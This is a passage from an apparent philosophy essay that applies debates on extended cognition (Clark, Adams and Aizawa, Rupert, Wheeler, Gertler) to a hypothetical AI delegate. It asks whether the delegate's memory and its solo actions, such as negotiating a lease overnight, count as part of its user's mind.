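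Clark's reply succeeds against the joke about the pencil, since a part need not have the properties of the whole. It does not establish that glue and trust are the right conditions for incorporation, and Clark allows that a reader may accept or reject his separate argument for them. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, thinks defenders should go further and deny there is a fallacy. In her view, once there is a minimal account of what makes a process cognitive, coupling is the best guide to where a cognitive system begins and ends. She points out that the nerve and muscle do form a larger neuromuscular system. Adams and Aizawa could accept this and repeat that the contraction still takes place only in the muscle. Their real disagreement with Clark is about whether the delegate's own processing must be cognitive or need only contribute in the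 right way to a larger process that is.

### Whether a delegate's states have content of their own

Adams and Aizawa wrote before delegates like Maya's existed, so applying their test to one extends their view to a case they did not discuss. The delegate has a stored record and a language model that reads it. The record consists of emails and notes in English, so its content is as conventional as that of Otto's notebook. The content of the model's internal states is harder to classify, because these states are long lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads and writes.

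If these states have only derived content, nothing in the delegate's search for the hallway promise passes the test by itself. Clark can still say that the whole process passes, because it includes Maya asking the question and accepting the answer. He cannot say this about the lease, because for four hours no state of Maya's brain took part in the bargaining. If the delegate had only derived content, the bargaining involved no non-derived content and would fail even on Clark's more generous reading of the requirement.

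Philosophers disagree about whether language models have only derived content. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that they do, because their output gets its meaning from people's practices of interpretation. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words mean something only if the right intentions lie behind them. A general intention to speak English is not enough, since a speaker often needs a more specific one to settle what an ambiguous phrase refers to. On this view, models have no such intentions.

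The opposing view is that a state can be about something because of its history and its relations to the world, whether or not anyone interprets it. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue that some language models meet this condition, especially those further trained on people's judgments of their answers. Cappelen and Dever (2021) defend a similar approach in *Making AI Intelligible*. They imagine a bank program that learned from millions of old cases scored by human assessors and gives a customer called Lucie a credit score of 550. They begin from the idea that this history makes the program's output about credit risk. They think existing theories of content are too closely modelled on human beings and need adjusting before they can apply to AI.

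On one popular theory of content, associated with Ruth Millikan, a state represents whatever it has the function of indicating. In animals, evolution supplies the functions. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) describes the resulting difficulty that a system could be organised just like a human brain and still lack the history that is supposed to give its states content. Language models did not evolve, but training, like evolution, keeps the internal arrangements that work and changes the ones that do not. If that is enough to give a state a function, the theory may allow models to have content of their own.

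Adams and Aizawa might object that models learn from human writing, since they describe non-derived content as content that does not depend on other content that existed before. A defender of the delegate can reply that this dependence is only historical and does not make the content of a model's states conventional. Adams and Aizawa give the same reply when Clark uses a similar argument about people. Clark had pointed out that overlapping circles represent overlapping sets only by convention, and that someone can picture such a diagram in her head. Adams and Aizawa answer that the mental picture depends on the convention only historically, just as nobody could have thought about cars before there were cars, and that this does not make its content conventional.

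Adams and Aizawa's argument about access to brain states also applies, at least in part, to an AI delegate. No convention assigns a meaning to each number inside a model. In Cappelen and Dever's story, Lucie points to the number 13,483 in the middle of the network and asks what it shows about her, and the bank insists that it means nothing by itself. People did judge the program's final scores during training, but teachers also mark children's sums, and that does not make the children's thoughts about numbers derived. The requirement of non-derived content therefore does not exclude a delegate as easily as it excludes a notebook.

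Having non-derived content would not by itself make the delegate a thinker. Adams and Aizawa also require the right kind of causal process, and several writers on language models separate content from thought. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that Coelho Mollo and Millière do not commit themselves on whether models have mental properties. The philosopher Grindrod uses Millikan's theory to argue that a model's words refer to things, but *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it may not follow that the model has a mind. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) goes further, arguing that on one standard theory, agents that store their plans as English sentences and act on them have beliefs, with English as their language of thought. Adams and Aizawa would probably object that English sentences are a clear example of derived content.

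If the delegate does think, it passes Adams and Aizawa's test, but this does not make it part of Maya, since a lawyer passes too. The nature of the delegate's states cannot settle whose thinking it does. Having states with content does not automatically make the delegate a separate thinker either, because the monkey's neuron may carry information about a spiral and still be only part of the monkey.

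### One delegate in place of many tools

Adams and Aizawa also argue that tools are too varied to form a single scientific kind with brains. The brain may use many kinds of processing, but biology limits how many. People can make tools out of anything and have them work on any principle. They ask what principles of information processing a piece of string, a rock and a DVD player could have in common. A science of both brains and tools would have to cover an open-ended collection of processes, which Adams and Aizawa call a motley.

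Clark replies that it is unwise to judge what scientists will find without doing the research. Researchers have already found the same mathematical patterns in things as different as the sizes of cities and the frequencies of words and sandpile avalanches. He adds that the brain's own processes may turn out to be just as varied. For example, the processing that produces visual experience may be quite different from the processing that guides the hands. Adams and Aizawa answer that a limited number of different processes is not an open-ended collection, and that Clark has not identified a regularity that covers both brains and tools.

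A general-purpose delegate weakens this argument, although neither side discussed one. Maya now uses one AI model in place of her diary, calculator, address book and filing cabinet. A science covering only people and such delegates would not need to find anything in common between string and DVD players.

There is now also a regularity of the sort that Clark could not point to. People find it harder to recall a fact about someone when they have learned several similar facts about her, which psychologists call the fan effect. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Interference Gap*, tested 112 people on sentences such as "The lawyer is in the park". They gave matching material to retrieval programs, which search a store of text for the passage that best fits a question, as a delegate might search Maya's mail. One equation fitted both:

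$$d'(f) = d'_0 - k \ln f$$

Here $d'$ measures how well the person or program tells the right memory from its competitors, $f$ is the number of facts linked to the same name, and $d'_0$ is the value of $d'$ when there is only one fact. $k$ measures how quickly performance falls as facts are added. It was 0.41 for people, 0.67 for a standard retrieval program and 0.44 for HippoRAG, a program modeled on the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. When the number of linked facts rose from one to four, people's accuracy fell from 91.2% to 71.8% and the standard program's fell from 94.1% to 58.2%. Guo and colleagues describe the differences as ones of degree, not kind.

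The finding by Guo and colleagues is less than Clark needs, because they tested people and programs separately and so found a pattern that each follows, not a law about a person joined to a program. A delegate is also less uniform than it looks from outside, since it may call on many other programs and its maker can replace the model. Adams and Aizawa have another reply. Even if everything outside the brain formed a single kind, cognition could still take place only in the brain if the brain's processes were different. With this reply, they no longer have to show that tools differ from one another, but they must show that delegates differ from brains.

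### Differences in memory

Critics have described such differences in most detail for memory. People who study a list usually remember the first items (the primacy effect) and the last items (the recency effect) better than the middle ones. A theory of human memory has to explain these effects, among others, but Otto's notebook does not produce them, since its middle pages are as legible as the first and last. According to Piredda, Adams and Aizawa treat another such finding, that people can generally hold only about five to seven letters in short-term memory, as a guide to what memory is like. They do not say that everything with a memory must have the same limit.

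Rupert, in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, adds two more effects. One is negative transfer. In the standard demonstration, people memorise a list of married couples. The experimenter then says that everyone has divorced and remarried, and asks them to learn the new couples. They learn the second list more slowly than the first, because having learned that John was married to Sally makes it harder to learn that he is now married to Mary. Someone who wrote both lists in a notebook would have no such trouble, because she would read the right answer from the second list at the first attempt.

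People remember connections better when they make them up themselves, which is called the generation effect. In one experiment, some people read sentences such as "The cow chased the ball", while others invented their own sentences for the same pairs of words. Those who invented sentences were better at recalling "ball" when the experimenter said "cow". Rupert sees no reason to expect this from a notebook, where the answer is equally easy to read whoever composed the sentence. A person might be able to arrange her notebook to show such effects, but they would be optional, whereas people who rely on their own memories cannot avoid them. He concludes that internal memory and outside records are different kinds of thing for the purposes of science.

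Language models are much less like notebooks in this respect. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) adapted the paired-list design for 39 models. They gave each model a long text that assigned values to 46 categories and repeatedly changed them, for example pairing "visual art" with impressionism and later with baroque. They then asked for either the first value or the latest. With three values per category, the models answered each question correctly about 94% of the time. With 300, they were right 24.6% of the time about the first value and only 3% about the latest. More than half of the errors about the latest value were earlier values from the same category, so old information was interfering with new, much as Sally interferes with Mary.

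This differs somewhat from Rupert's effect, because negative transfer is slower learning and the models did not learn the lists over repeated attempts. The results also differ from those usually found in people. In experiments of this type, new information generally disrupts people's memory of old information more than the reverse, but all 39 models had more trouble with the latest values than with the first. The gap varied widely between models. On a combined score with a maximum of about 188, OpenAI's o1 got 186.4 for first values and 22.0 for latest ones, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 178.4 and 170.3. A delegate with o1's weakness could lose track of the current offer in a long negotiation, whereas a person who wrote each offer in a notebook could read the latest figure at the bottom.

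The results on primacy and recency depend on the task. Cao, Schooler and Zafarani (2025), in *Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models*, found neither effect when they gave GPT-4.1 lists of 12 words, because it recognised every word. Guo and colleagues used lists of 20 sentences and found both effects in people, who did best on the last items. The retrieval programs also did worst on the middle items, but they did best on the first.

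| Correct answers by position in the list | First | Tenth | Twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 78.3% | 52.1% | 84.7% |
| Standard retrieval program | 89.2% | 61.4% | 68.3% |
| HippoRAG | 86.4% | 68.9% | 78.1% |

There is less evidence about the generation effect. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* (2023) reports that a language model, like people, recalled facts better when the text elaborated on them, and that it also showed primacy and recency effects. Elaboration is related to generation, but the experiment Rupert describes compared sentences people had made up with sentences they were given.

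Some models remember far more than people do. In *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models*, Wang, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) gave ten memory tasks to 50 people and nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The people could repeat 6.88 digits on average, and every model could repeat 20. Telling the models to imitate a person with a limited memory made little difference on most tasks. Wang and colleagues then made the models write at most four notes summarising what they had read and answer from the notes alone, and their scores came much closer to the human scores.

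That result supports Rupert's claim that such effects are optional outside the head, since a developer can add a human-like limit or leave it out. Interference may be optional for a delegate too. If the delegate kept the latest offer in a separate file and looked there first, older offers would not interfere with retrieving it. But the user does not make these design choices, and she may be no more able to avoid the delegate's errors than those of her own memory.

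### What a match would prove

If a delegate's memory matched human memory in all these effects, Rupert and Adams and Aizawa would lose one of their main reasons for putting the two in different scientific kinds. But similar results can have different causes. *Lost in the Middle* (2025) traces much of the primacy effect in models to the fact that most of them process each word using only the words before it. A model without this restriction did not show the effect. *Aspects of human memory and Large Language Models* traces the human-like patterns to the statistics of the text that models learn from. Neither explanation shows that models remember by the same mechanism as people.

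The delegate's memory could still be cognitive even if it did not match human memory. Piredda argues that an animal's memory might lack the characteristic limits of human memory, and scientists would still call it memory. She would define memory broadly, as the capacity to retain things, whatever the amount. Rupert objects to this kind of proposal because a definition broad enough to include notebooks explains little. The delegate is a better candidate for memory than a notebook, because the equation Guo and colleagues fitted makes definite predictions about both people and machines. But the equation covers only a few effects, and in the same experiments, people and the standard program differed in which end of a list they remembered better.

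The experiments also tested people and machines separately, but the claim about Maya is about what she and the delegate do together. Rupert's thought experiments give the person free use of her notebook during the test. A comparable experiment would let people use their delegates while learning and recalling the couples, and would look for negative transfer in their answers. If the delegate supplied the right name each time, negative transfer might disappear when the person and the model worked together, even though each showed it alone.

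Even if an external memory worked exactly like human memory, Clark's question about whose mind it is part of would remain open. Maya's next-door neighbour has the same kind of memory as she does, with primacy, recency, negative transfer and the generation effect, but his memory is not part of her mind.

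## Rupert: one thinker who uses outside help

Maya and her neighbour have the same kind of memory, so something else must make her memory hers. Rupert thinks it is hers because it is part of a lasting system of mechanisms that together produce all her intelligent behaviour. He argues that we need only one such system per person to explain what people do, and he proposes a way to work out which mechanisms belong to it. He does not require them to be inside the skull, so a delegate could in principle be part of the system.

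### Why the embedded explanation wins a tie

In one of Rupert's examples, a man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other person in the room. He could compare everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of her, but looking for the only thing that shows signs of life takes less effort. The absence of anyone else helps explain his success, but the man is the only thinker in this explanation. The explanation is embedded, meaning that his thinking happens inside his head and relies on his surroundings.

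*Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition* argues that explanations in which a person uses outside help cover the same facts as extended ones. Rupert then appeals to conservatism, the principle that when two theories explain the facts equally well, scientists should prefer the one that overturns less of what they already accept. Psychologists already treat individual people as the ones who think. The extended view would often replace the person with a unit made of her and some of her surroundings, so it has to explain more to justify the change.

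The embedded explanation of the hallway case is that Maya wanted to know what she had promised, asked the delegate, read its answer and believed it. The extended explanation is that she remembered. Clark and Chalmers think the extra steps make an explanation needlessly complex, but Rupert replies that they are informative. For example, Otto would perform differently in a memory test from someone who had memorised the list, and the fact that he looks things up explains why. Similarly, if Maya bought the wrong paint because the delegate had confused two emails, an explanation of her mistake would have to include her question and the delegate's answer.

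A defender can say much the same about ordinary memory. When Inga takes a wrong turn, a psychologist may break her remembering into steps to find out what went wrong, and nobody concludes that one of the steps was outside her mind. Conservatism also matters only when the two views are otherwise equally good, and Clark (2007), in *Curing Cognitive Hiccups*, denies that they are. He argues that the conservative view could obscure much that is valuable in these cases. It is hard to see what that view obscures about the hallway. Clark's argument has a better chance with the letter. The embedded explanation there is a long list of tiny exchanges, and a theory of Maya and the delegate together might reveal a pattern in them. But that theory would have to predict something that the list does not.

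### Two bad reasons for including the delegate

Rupert uses his comparison with the invasion of Poland to answer the argument that a person's surroundings must be part of her thinking because nobody can fully understand her thinking without studying them. He says this argument lacks a premise, which might be that we should treat A and B as a single system whenever B matters enough to our understanding of A. But he finds this premise too vague to use, because it doesn't specify how much B has to matter. Depending on the threshold, there might be countless systems, many of them very short-lived, or only one, since everything is related to everything else. The premise could also imply that Maya and her landlord are a single system, because nobody can understand how she came to have a two-year lease without knowing what the landlord wanted. Yet the landlord is not part of Maya.

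Rupert also finds a dilemma in the conditions of glue and trust. Otto can call directory assistance whenever he wants a phone number, always does, and believes what the operator tells him. By the first three conditions, he already believes the right number for everyone in the directory, which is absurd. The fourth condition, conscious endorsement, avoids this because Otto has never consciously endorsed most of those numbers. But conscious endorsement happens inside the person. If an outside record counts only once she has consciously endorsed it, it seems more natural to say that she uses the record than that it is part of her mind.

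A delegate makes the first half of the dilemma worse because it can search the web and every message Maya has received. Without the fourth condition, she would have beliefs about thousands of emails she never opened. The condition rules these out but keeps her belief about the hallway, because she made that promise herself. Rupert admits that a defender can consistently accept the fourth condition and still count the record as part of her mind. He objects that the defender then has little reason to prefer this description to the embedded one.

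### If the delegate has a mind

Rupert limits his 2004 argument to individual thinkers. This sets aside the work of Edwin Hutchins, who studied how teams navigate large ships and concluded that a team can remember or perceive as a unit. Rupert does not rule this out, but he starts with individuals because he thinks most people get confused when they ask whether groups have mental states.

Unlike a notebook, a delegate might have a mind. If it doesn't, Maya is one thinker with an elaborate tool, and Rupert's argument applies to her as it does to Otto. If it does, Maya and the delegate are a case of the type he set aside. Conservatism would still support describing them as two thinkers who rely on each other, because psychologists already describe a person and her secretary that way, which makes it the least disruptive description.

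Rupert's brief discussion of AI supports the same conclusion. Researchers who build a program for diagnosing illness want to use it with any patient, and would gain nothing by treating the program and one patient as a single intelligent system. He says that the intelligence of AI systems consists largely in their flexibility as self-contained units that work in various environments. On this view, the delegate is the unit and Maya is part of its environment. This description fits the underlying model better than it fits a delegate with three years of records about one person, because the model could work just as well for the landlord.

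### At least one system, and at most one

In *What Is a Cognitive System?* (2019), Rupert divides his argument into two steps. The "at least one" step starts from the success of experiments on individuals, which find consistent patterns even when the materials and conditions vary. One such pattern is the illusory truth effect, in which people are more inclined to believe a statement they have met before. This success would be mysterious if people did not each carry a fairly stable cognitive system from one situation to the next. But it doesn't show that this inner system is the only one, and Rupert says that assuming so would beg the question.

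The "at most one" step rests on the claim that a second system would explain nothing new. Clark and Chalmers mention a Scrabble player who rearranges the tiles on her rack to help her think of words. Her inner system and the regular ways it interacts with tiles explain how she finds the words. Someone who says that the player and the tiles form a further cognitive system still needs the inner system, the tiles and their interaction to explain this, so the further system adds to the theory without explaining anything more.

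Rupert points out that the argument counts only against introducing a different kind of system. If a person and a device turned out to be a unit in the same way the inner system is, scientists would have to count the two together as a cognitive system too. He therefore needs to explain what makes the inner system a unit.

Rupert takes his cue from cognitive science, where every successful style of modelling distinguishes a lasting architecture from the things that come and go as it works. A Scrabble player, for example, keeps her memory after the game but puts the tiles back in the bag. Clark, by contrast, thinks people use whatever mix of resources will do the job with least effort, so a person's cognitive system can grow for one task and shrink for the next.

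Wilson, reviewing Rupert's book *Cognitive Systems and the Extended Mind*, agrees that cognitive systems matter but doubts that they have to be as durable as Rupert requires. He and Clark have argued that extended systems can be one-off, repeatable or semi-permanent. He also doubts that anyone needs a general principle for separating causes of thinking from parts of it, since cognitive scientists have managed without one. Even if Rupert is right about durability, that gives him little reason to exclude Maya's delegate, which she has had for three years, so what matters is how it works with the rest of her.

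### The co-contribution measure

Rupert takes flexibility to be the heart of intelligence. People can switch from one task to another, or find a new way of doing the same task, and he thinks they can do this because they have many mechanisms that are ready to work together in different combinations. His measure picks out the mechanisms that do so:

1. Take one person at one time, and list the mechanisms that have made a distinctive causal contribution to any of her intelligent behaviour. Form every possible set of two or more of them.
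2. Split each set into two groups in every possible way. For each kind of behaviour, find the probability that one group contributes, given that every member of the other group does.
3. Rank all these probabilities.
4. Find the natural gap between the high ones and the low ones. Rupert expects a gap if integrated systems are a real kind of thing.
5. Count how often each mechanism appears in the sets above the gap, and rank the mechanisms by this number.
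6. Find the gap in the second ranking, between mechanisms that appear often and mechanisms that do not.
7. The person's cognitive system consists of all the mechanisms above the second gap and nothing else.

Rupert illustrates this with the example of avoiding obstacles and four mechanisms. One detects edges, one computes distance from the difference between the two eyes' images, one computes shape from shading, and one controls movement.

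| Size of set | Number of sets | Probabilities for each set | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two mechanisms | 6 | 2 | 12 |
| Three mechanisms | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| Four mechanisms | 1 | 14 | 14 |
| All sets | 11 | | 50 |

A pair gives two probabilities, because each member can be conditional on the other. A set of three gives six, because any one mechanism can be conditional on the other two, and any two on the third. The full set of four gives fourteen: eight from splitting it into one and three, and six from splitting it into two and two. For $n$ mechanisms, the total across all sets of two or more is $3^n - 2^{n+1} + 1$, so ten mechanisms would give 57,002 probabilities for a single kind of behaviour. Nobody could do this for a whole brain, and Rupert offers the procedure as a description of what integration is, not as a practical method.

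The probabilities can differ by direction. When the visual mechanisms help someone avoid a chair, the movement mechanism almost certainly helps too. But people also move around familiar rooms in the dark, so the movement mechanism often works without shape-from-shading. Movement control may therefore appear above the gap less often than the three visual mechanisms do, but still often enough to belong.

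Rupert reports Clark's objection that it was unclear how the measure would treat a brain made of separate modules that hardly affect one another. Rupert answers that mechanisms can contribute to the same behaviour without interacting, just as two people may tend to give to the same charity without having met. His informal descriptions had sometimes suggested that the mechanisms interact, but the formal measure does not require this.

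This answer makes the measure independent of coupling. Two mechanisms can belong to the same person without being connected to each other, and a device closely connected to a person can still fail to belong if it helps with only one thing. If Maya's delegate passes, it will be because of the range of her behaviour it contributes to and the other mechanisms that contribute alongside it.

Colin Klein raised the problem of things that contribute to nearly everything, such as light. Rupert excludes oxygen because its contribution to thought isn't distinctive, since it contributes as much to digestion. He holds that a cognitive system is a lasting collection of particular mechanisms that contribute repeatedly, and he excludes light because it is not a mechanism and no particular bit of it contributes twice. Maya's stored records meet this requirement, but the model that reads them may not if the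 company runs each request on whatever machine is free and replaces the model every few months.

In *Memory, Natural Kinds, and Cognitive Extension* (2013), Rupert had also argued for leaving out things like the sun because all existing models of cognition treat them as background. That reason is less convincing for AI delegates. Most models of human thinking leave them out too, but psychologists built many of those models before AI delegates existed.

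### A delegate for one task and a delegate for nearly all

The numbers in this example are invented. Maya has kept promises, written letters, planned trips, budgeted, shopped and chatted with friends ten times each. Her own planning, memory and language mechanisms contributed every time. Treating the delegate as a fourth mechanism and considering only pairs of mechanisms gives 12 probabilities for each kind of behaviour. Probabilities of 0.9 or higher are above the gap.

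Suppose first that Maya uses the delegate only for letters, and that it helped with nine of the ten letters. The probability that the delegate contributes to a letter, given that her memory does, is 0.9. The probability that her memory contributes, given that the delegate does, is 1. Both probabilities are the same for her planning and her language, so the delegate appears above the gap six times for letters and never for anything else. Each of her own mechanisms appears there 26 times.

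Now suppose it helps on nine occasions out of ten with everything except chatting. It appears six times for each of five kinds of behaviour, or 30 times in all, and each of her own mechanisms appears 34 times.

| How Maya uses the delegate | Each of her own mechanisms | The delegate |
|---|---|---|
| Only for letters | 26 | 6 |
| For everything except chatting | 34 | 30 |
| For everything except chatting, and it also acts alone 30 times in each of those five areas | 29 | 15 |

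A clear gap separates the delegate that only helps with letters from Maya's own mechanisms. The second delegate is close to those mechanisms, and if the list also included a calculator that she used only for budgeting, the gap would probably fall between the calculator and everything else. Rupert thinks that most people's cognitive systems stay within their bodies, because outside tools tend to have a single purpose or get used once. But he allows that a tool, perhaps an iPhone, could be part of someone's cognitive system if it consistently contributed to many kinds of behaviour in many contexts, alongside a changing set of equally versatile mechanisms. A general-purpose delegate fits that description better than a phone did when he wrote.

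The last row of the table covers the case where the delegate also works while Maya sleeps. In each of the five areas, it has now contributed 39 times, and her memory contributed on only nine of those occasions. The probability that her memory contributes, given that the delegate does, therefore falls from 1 to about 0.23. The probability that the delegate contributes, given that her memory does, is still 0.9, so the delegate loses half of its appearances, from 30 to 15. By this measure, the case for counting the delegate as part of Maya weakens as she leaves it more to do alone.

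Maya's instruction setting a ceiling on the rent was certainly one of the causes of the overnight bargaining, so a defender might reply that her planning contributed to it. But an employer's instructions are also among the causes of nearly everything her staff do at work. If instructions given hours earlier count as a contribution, an employee who helps with most of her affairs would score as well as the delegate.

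A score of 15 might also put the delegate between Maya's own mechanisms and her calculator, in which case it would be more than a tool but less than a faculty. Rupert considers the possibility that the ranking has more than one gap. He thinks the most interesting version of extended cognition is about the most tightly integrated group of causes, but he allows that weaker versions might be about causes of intermediate status.

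### Faculties that fall out of use

A person can also lose parts under the measure. Rupert made this point in reply to Felipe de Brigard, who pointed out that as people age, some tasks shift from areas at the back of the brain to areas nearer the front. De Brigard thought the measure could not account for such changes because it depended on how often mechanisms are active.

Rupert answers that how often something happens is irrelevant to a conditional probability. He has seen the band Yes only twice, and the singer Jon Anderson was there both times, so in his experience the probability of seeing Anderson at a Yes concert is 1. He has spent about a quarter of his adult life in Seattle and seen police there many times, but the probability that he is in Seattle, given that he can see police, is only about 0.25.

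He then shows how quickly disuse can take effect. Suppose one mechanism regularly works with twelve others on some task. The probabilities are high in both directions, so it appears 24 times above the gap. The brain then starts using a different mechanism in its place, while the other twelve carry on as before. The probability that the old mechanism contributes, given that one of the others does, falls towards zero. The reverse probability stays high, because whenever the old mechanism did contribute, the others did too. Its appearances drop from 24 to 12, which may be too few for it to still qualify.

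Something similar could happen if Maya let the delegate keep track of her appointments. She would go on planning, talking and travelling, but her own memory for appointments would no longer contribute to these activities. That memory could then drop out of her cognitive system as the delegate became part of it, even though her brain was uninjured. The memory might remain part of the system if the same mechanism also helped with other things, such as remembering birthdays.

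Rupert was not satisfied with a measure that looked only at a person's past. Someone who has seen a band twice, with the same guest performer each time, will wrongly think the guest is a member. He therefore proposes also counting what would have happened in other realistic circumstances, perhaps by averaging over possible life histories close to the actual one. An unused mechanism that is still "wired up and ready to go" can then stay in the system, while one that could no longer contribute drops further than before, from 24 to 0.

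Under this amendment, Maya's memory for appointments is still part of her cognitive system, however rarely she uses it, as long as she could remember her appointments if the service went down for a week. Studies of whether people lose skills they hand to AI are therefore directly relevant to what counts as part of that system.

The amendment also applies to the delegate. In some life histories close to Maya's actual one, she stops paying for the service, or the company withdraws it. The delegate would contribute nothing there, so its average contribution would fall. Her own memory is at less risk, since nobody can cancel it.

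### Whether people and delegates share a kind of memory

In *A Tale of Two Dilemmas*, Wheeler (2015) disputes Rupert's claim that inner memory and outside records belong to different scientific kinds. He presents Rupert's position as a dilemma for those who count outside records as memory. If they define memory in detail, outside records don't qualify, and if they define it loosely, as storing and retrieving information, the category explains too little to be a real kind. In the loose sense, a man who lives in a library knows everything in its books, but this tells us almost nothing about which questions he could answer or how quickly.

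Wheeler had argued that the loose category is scientifically useful. If psychologists met a person whose memory did not show the generation effect, he predicted, they would still study it as a form of memory. Rupert doubts this, and adds that a word can be useful for organising research without naming a kind. For example, "Bell Labs research" is a handy name for everything that came out of one company's laboratories, but the inventions have no deeper unity. His stricter test is whether scientists can extend a successful model of one case to another with small changes, such as adding a term or adjusting a value.

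Delegates may do better on this test than the notebooks Rupert discusses. Guo and colleagues' equation for interference in memory fits both people and retrieval programs with only its values changed, which looks like the sort of adjustment Rupert has in mind. But the equation describes only performance, and Rupert wants the models of the underlying mechanisms to overlap.

Wheeler also offers an example that he thinks escapes the dilemma. William Bechtel proposed that people often reason by using a pattern-recognising network in the brain to work on symbols outside it, such as the lines of a written proof. Wheeler treats the network and the written symbols as one system that manipulates symbols by rules. This category is detailed and comes from established psychology, so it avoids the charge of looseness, and part of each such system is outside the head. But Bechtel himself seems to place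 the cognitive part inside the head, and Rupert could accept the whole model as an embedded explanation.

If Wheeler is right, the words on the screen were part of Maya's thinking when she wrote her letter. The same would be true if she had used an ordinary word processor. The example supports extended cognition, but it doesn't show that the delegate's choice of which words to suggest was also hers.

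Wheeler is closer to Rupert than he first appears, because both make what counts as part of a mind depend on integration, though only Rupert gives a formula for integration. Wheeler considers a program, unknown to the computer's owner, that can calculate dates in the Mayan calendar thousands of years ahead. He says the program is not part of her mind, and would not be even if it were inside her head, because it is not integrated with the rest of her thinking.

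### Whose behaviour goes into the calculation

Rupert's formula starts from a given person's behaviour, so someone must first decide which behaviour is Maya's. That is easy for the letter but disputed for the lease. If the delegate's solo work is not Maya's behaviour, it is left out of the calculation and the delegate's score stays at 30, but if it is hers, the score falls to 15. Crediting Maya with what the delegate does alone therefore weakens the case for counting the delegate as part of her. A single night of bargaining would have little effect on the score, but years of it could have a larger one.

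Rupert's account of the self does not solve this problem, because a person can own a state without having decided anything. Rupert identifies the self with the cognitive architecture, and says that the self owns any state that belongs to one of the architecture's mechanisms. Someone could calculate the delegate's score from the letters and other things that Maya plainly did, find that the delegate belongs to her architecture, and conclude that its states are hers even at night. But owning the state in which the delegate accepted two years would not make accepting them her decision, just as owning her diaphragm does not make her hiccups decisions.

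The result also depends on how finely one divides the delegate. The example treated it as a single mechanism, but it too has some way of planning, storing information and using language. If these count as three mechanisms that always work together, and the solo work stays the same, each of them appears 35 times above the gap and each of Maya's appears 39 times. These counts are much closer than the earlier 15 and 29. The delegate's mechanisms score well largely by working with one another, because the fifth step counts how often a mechanism appears regardless of which others it appears with.

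In an extreme case, Maya's three mechanisms and the delegate's three might never contribute to anything together. If both groups did the same kinds of thing equally often, all six would still get the same score, and the procedure would place them in a single system. Rupert could reply that he designed the measure for one subject's behaviour, and that nobody should combine two subjects' behaviour in one calculation. But then we cannot use the measure to decide whether Maya and her delegate are one subject or two.

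## A second agent, or a new agent made of two

Whether Otto and his notebook are one subject or two makes little practical difference, because a notebook never does anything by itself. In the draft paper *The Narrow Mind*, Gertler imagines Otto with a robot that can act by itself. Otto programs it with the contents of the notebook so that it can go with him to the museum and remind him on the way where he is heading.

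### Otto's robot

In the original story, Otto reads the entry, thinks that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. If the entry were 51st Street and he misread it as 53rd, he would still walk to 53rd. Gertler infers that the thought explains the walk, and that the entry matters only as one of the thought's causes. Contributing to the walk doesn't make the entry a belief, since the pavement contributes too. To play the role of a belief, the entry would have to produce behaviour without Otto having a thought first.

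On Clark and Chalmers's view, the robot contains some of Otto's standing beliefs, meaning beliefs he holds without currently thinking about them. If standing beliefs can produce his behaviour directly, then whatever the robot does because of them seems to be Otto's behaviour. Clark and Chalmers could require that a person's behaviour involve his own body. But they also say that skull and skin are not sacred, and Gertler doubts that any principled rule would exclude the robot and include an artificial leg. This requirement would also include too much. Suppose the robot, acting on information Otto gave it long ago, hits him on the knee and his leg shoots out. His beliefs caused his body to move, but a knee jerk is a standard example of a movement that a person does not perform.

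Maya's lease has the same structure. The ceiling on the rent was in the delegate's records, and it shaped the delegate's offers all night without Maya thinking about it. Anyone who counts the acceptance as her behaviour would have to embrace the result that Gertler finds absurd. A woman who sets a mousetrap before bed can kill a mouse while she is asleep, which may seem to make that result less absurd. But her behaviour was setting the trap, and the mouse died as a result, so we can say that she killed it without treating the trap as part of her. Maya's case also differs because the delegate chose the length of the lease, whereas setting the trap left nothing to be decided.

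Clark and Chalmers could reply that stored information always works through a thought. This is true in the hallway case, where Maya read the answer, believed it and went out to buy paint. But the reply doesn't cover the lease case, because no thought of hers came between the stored ceiling and the signature. A defender who wants to cover both cases must say that standing states sometimes produce behaviour directly. Gertler allows that there may be independent reasons to think so, and people do seem to drive home without thinking about the route. The defender would then need to explain why the robot's movements are not Otto's, or accept that they are.

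A later example is closer to an AI delegate. In Gertler's *Privacy and dispositional beliefs*, Otto is a neuroscientist who expects to develop Alzheimer's disease, so he links his brain by satellite to a computer in his house. The computer scans his brain, selects on its own what to store, and keeps its information up to date. When he needs the museum's address, the computer may bring it to mind or simply guide him towards 53rd Street. This answers the objection that a notebook, unlike a memory, does not update itself when its owner learns something new. Maya's delegate also revises its records. But Otto still walks to the museum himself, even when the computer guides him, whereas the delegate accepted the lease without Maya moving at all.

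### Elsa and the demon

In the other case from Gertler's draft, the outside thing controls the person. An evil demon gives Elsa, who is otherwise normal, whatever beliefs it likes. She seems to meet all four glue-and-trust conditions. The demon never sleeps, so it is constantly available. The beliefs simply occur to her, with no messages to decode, and she cannot help accepting them. The past endorsement came when Elsa, wanting to be rid of some unpleasant beliefs, took the demon to be good and willingly gave it control of her thoughts. Yet when she reads Descartes and wonders whether a demon controls her, she is surely wondering about something outside her own mind.

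One objection is that the fourth condition requires Elsa to have endorsed the particular information, and she endorsed only its source. But Clark and Chalmers doubt that this condition is necessary, and without it the demon qualifies more easily as part of her mind. Another objection is that Elsa is stuck with the demon's beliefs rather than trusting them, whereas Otto could reject an entry that looked wrong. This is a real difference, though people are also stuck with most of what they see and remember. The remaining option is to accept that the demon is part of Elsa's mind, as Gertler expects Clark and Chalmers to do.

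Maya is more like Elsa than Otto in that she has authorised a source and does not see everything it produces before it takes effect. If a general grant of authority counted as past endorsement, the two-year term would meet a condition that it otherwise fails. But reading the condition that way would also make a demon part of its victim.

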